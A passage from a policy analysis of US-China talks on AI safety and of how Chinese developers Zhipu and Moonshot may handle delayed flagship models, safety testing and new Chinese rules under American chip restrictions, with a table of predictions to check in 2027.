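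Both governments also have reasons to hold back. A detailed report could show a rival how capable a secret model is, or which network it got into. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the talks take place inside the trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead on trade, also led the first round. Beijing might therefore offer or withhold safety information to get easier access to chips. Sheehan thinks Washington should walk away if easier access is all Chinese officials want. Analysts would learn little from a quiet channel in its first year, since there might have been no incidents, no agreed threshold or no willingness to report. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a Taiwanese report from before the meeting, gives 27 November as the date of the next dialogue.

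### A test for 2027

The American chip rule has put Chinese developers under new pressure. Two delayed flagship models and two sets of rules should show how the developers and Beijing respond. The table lists what each explanation predicts, and an analyst could check those predictions on 30 June and 31 December 2027.

| What to watch | If the state is reckless | If it is merely competing | If it lacks the capacity for safety work |
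|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5, expected in the first quarter of 2027 or later | Zhipu drops checks it made on GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4, or releases the model despite a serious failure, and officials know | Zhipu launches when the model can sell, with checks similar to those on its earlier models and on comparable American ones | The model is late or smaller than planned; its tests are thin but improve when Zhipu gets more chips or outside help |
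| Kimi K4, expected around January 2027 on the old schedule, or mid-2027 if Moonshot loses its overseas chips | Moonshot skips the hacking tests it ran on K3.1 Pro to meet a date that officials set | Moonshot times the launch to suit customers and investors and repeats its earlier tests | Moonshot delays K4 or builds on K3 again, and admits that it could not run some tests |
| The agent-safety standard | Officials shelve it or exempt leading laboratories after the chip rule begins to hurt | Companies win transition periods and softer wording that apply to everyone | Officials adopt it, but few people can carry out the tests, or the methods stay vague |
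| The filing rules | A named flagship opens without an assessment, or after failing one | Reviews get faster for all low-risk services | Reviews still concentrate on speech because officials can't test for dangerous abilities |

Releasing K4 early would not be enough to put Moonshot in the first column. The company was aiming to list on the Hong Kong stock market in the first quarter of 2027, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026), so it had an ordinary reason to want a new flagship model on sale by then.

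The companies' decisions about whether to publish their models' parameters will also be hard to interpret. GLM-5.5 is above the size threshold in China's proposed export controls, which a source told Reuters would probably be adopted by the end of 2026, as The Standard reports. If Zhipu keeps the model on its own servers, it may only be obeying the law.

To tell the first column from the third, an analyst would need to know what happened after a laboratory got help. If American and British testers shared suitable tests with Zhipu, and Zhipu had enough computing power to run them, skipping the tests would be a choice. The best comparison for telling the first column from the second is an American open-weight release of similar ability from the same months.

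Some rows may stay blank. If both flagships are delayed until 2028, analysts will have only the two sets of rules as evidence, which show what Beijing requires but not what the laboratories do.
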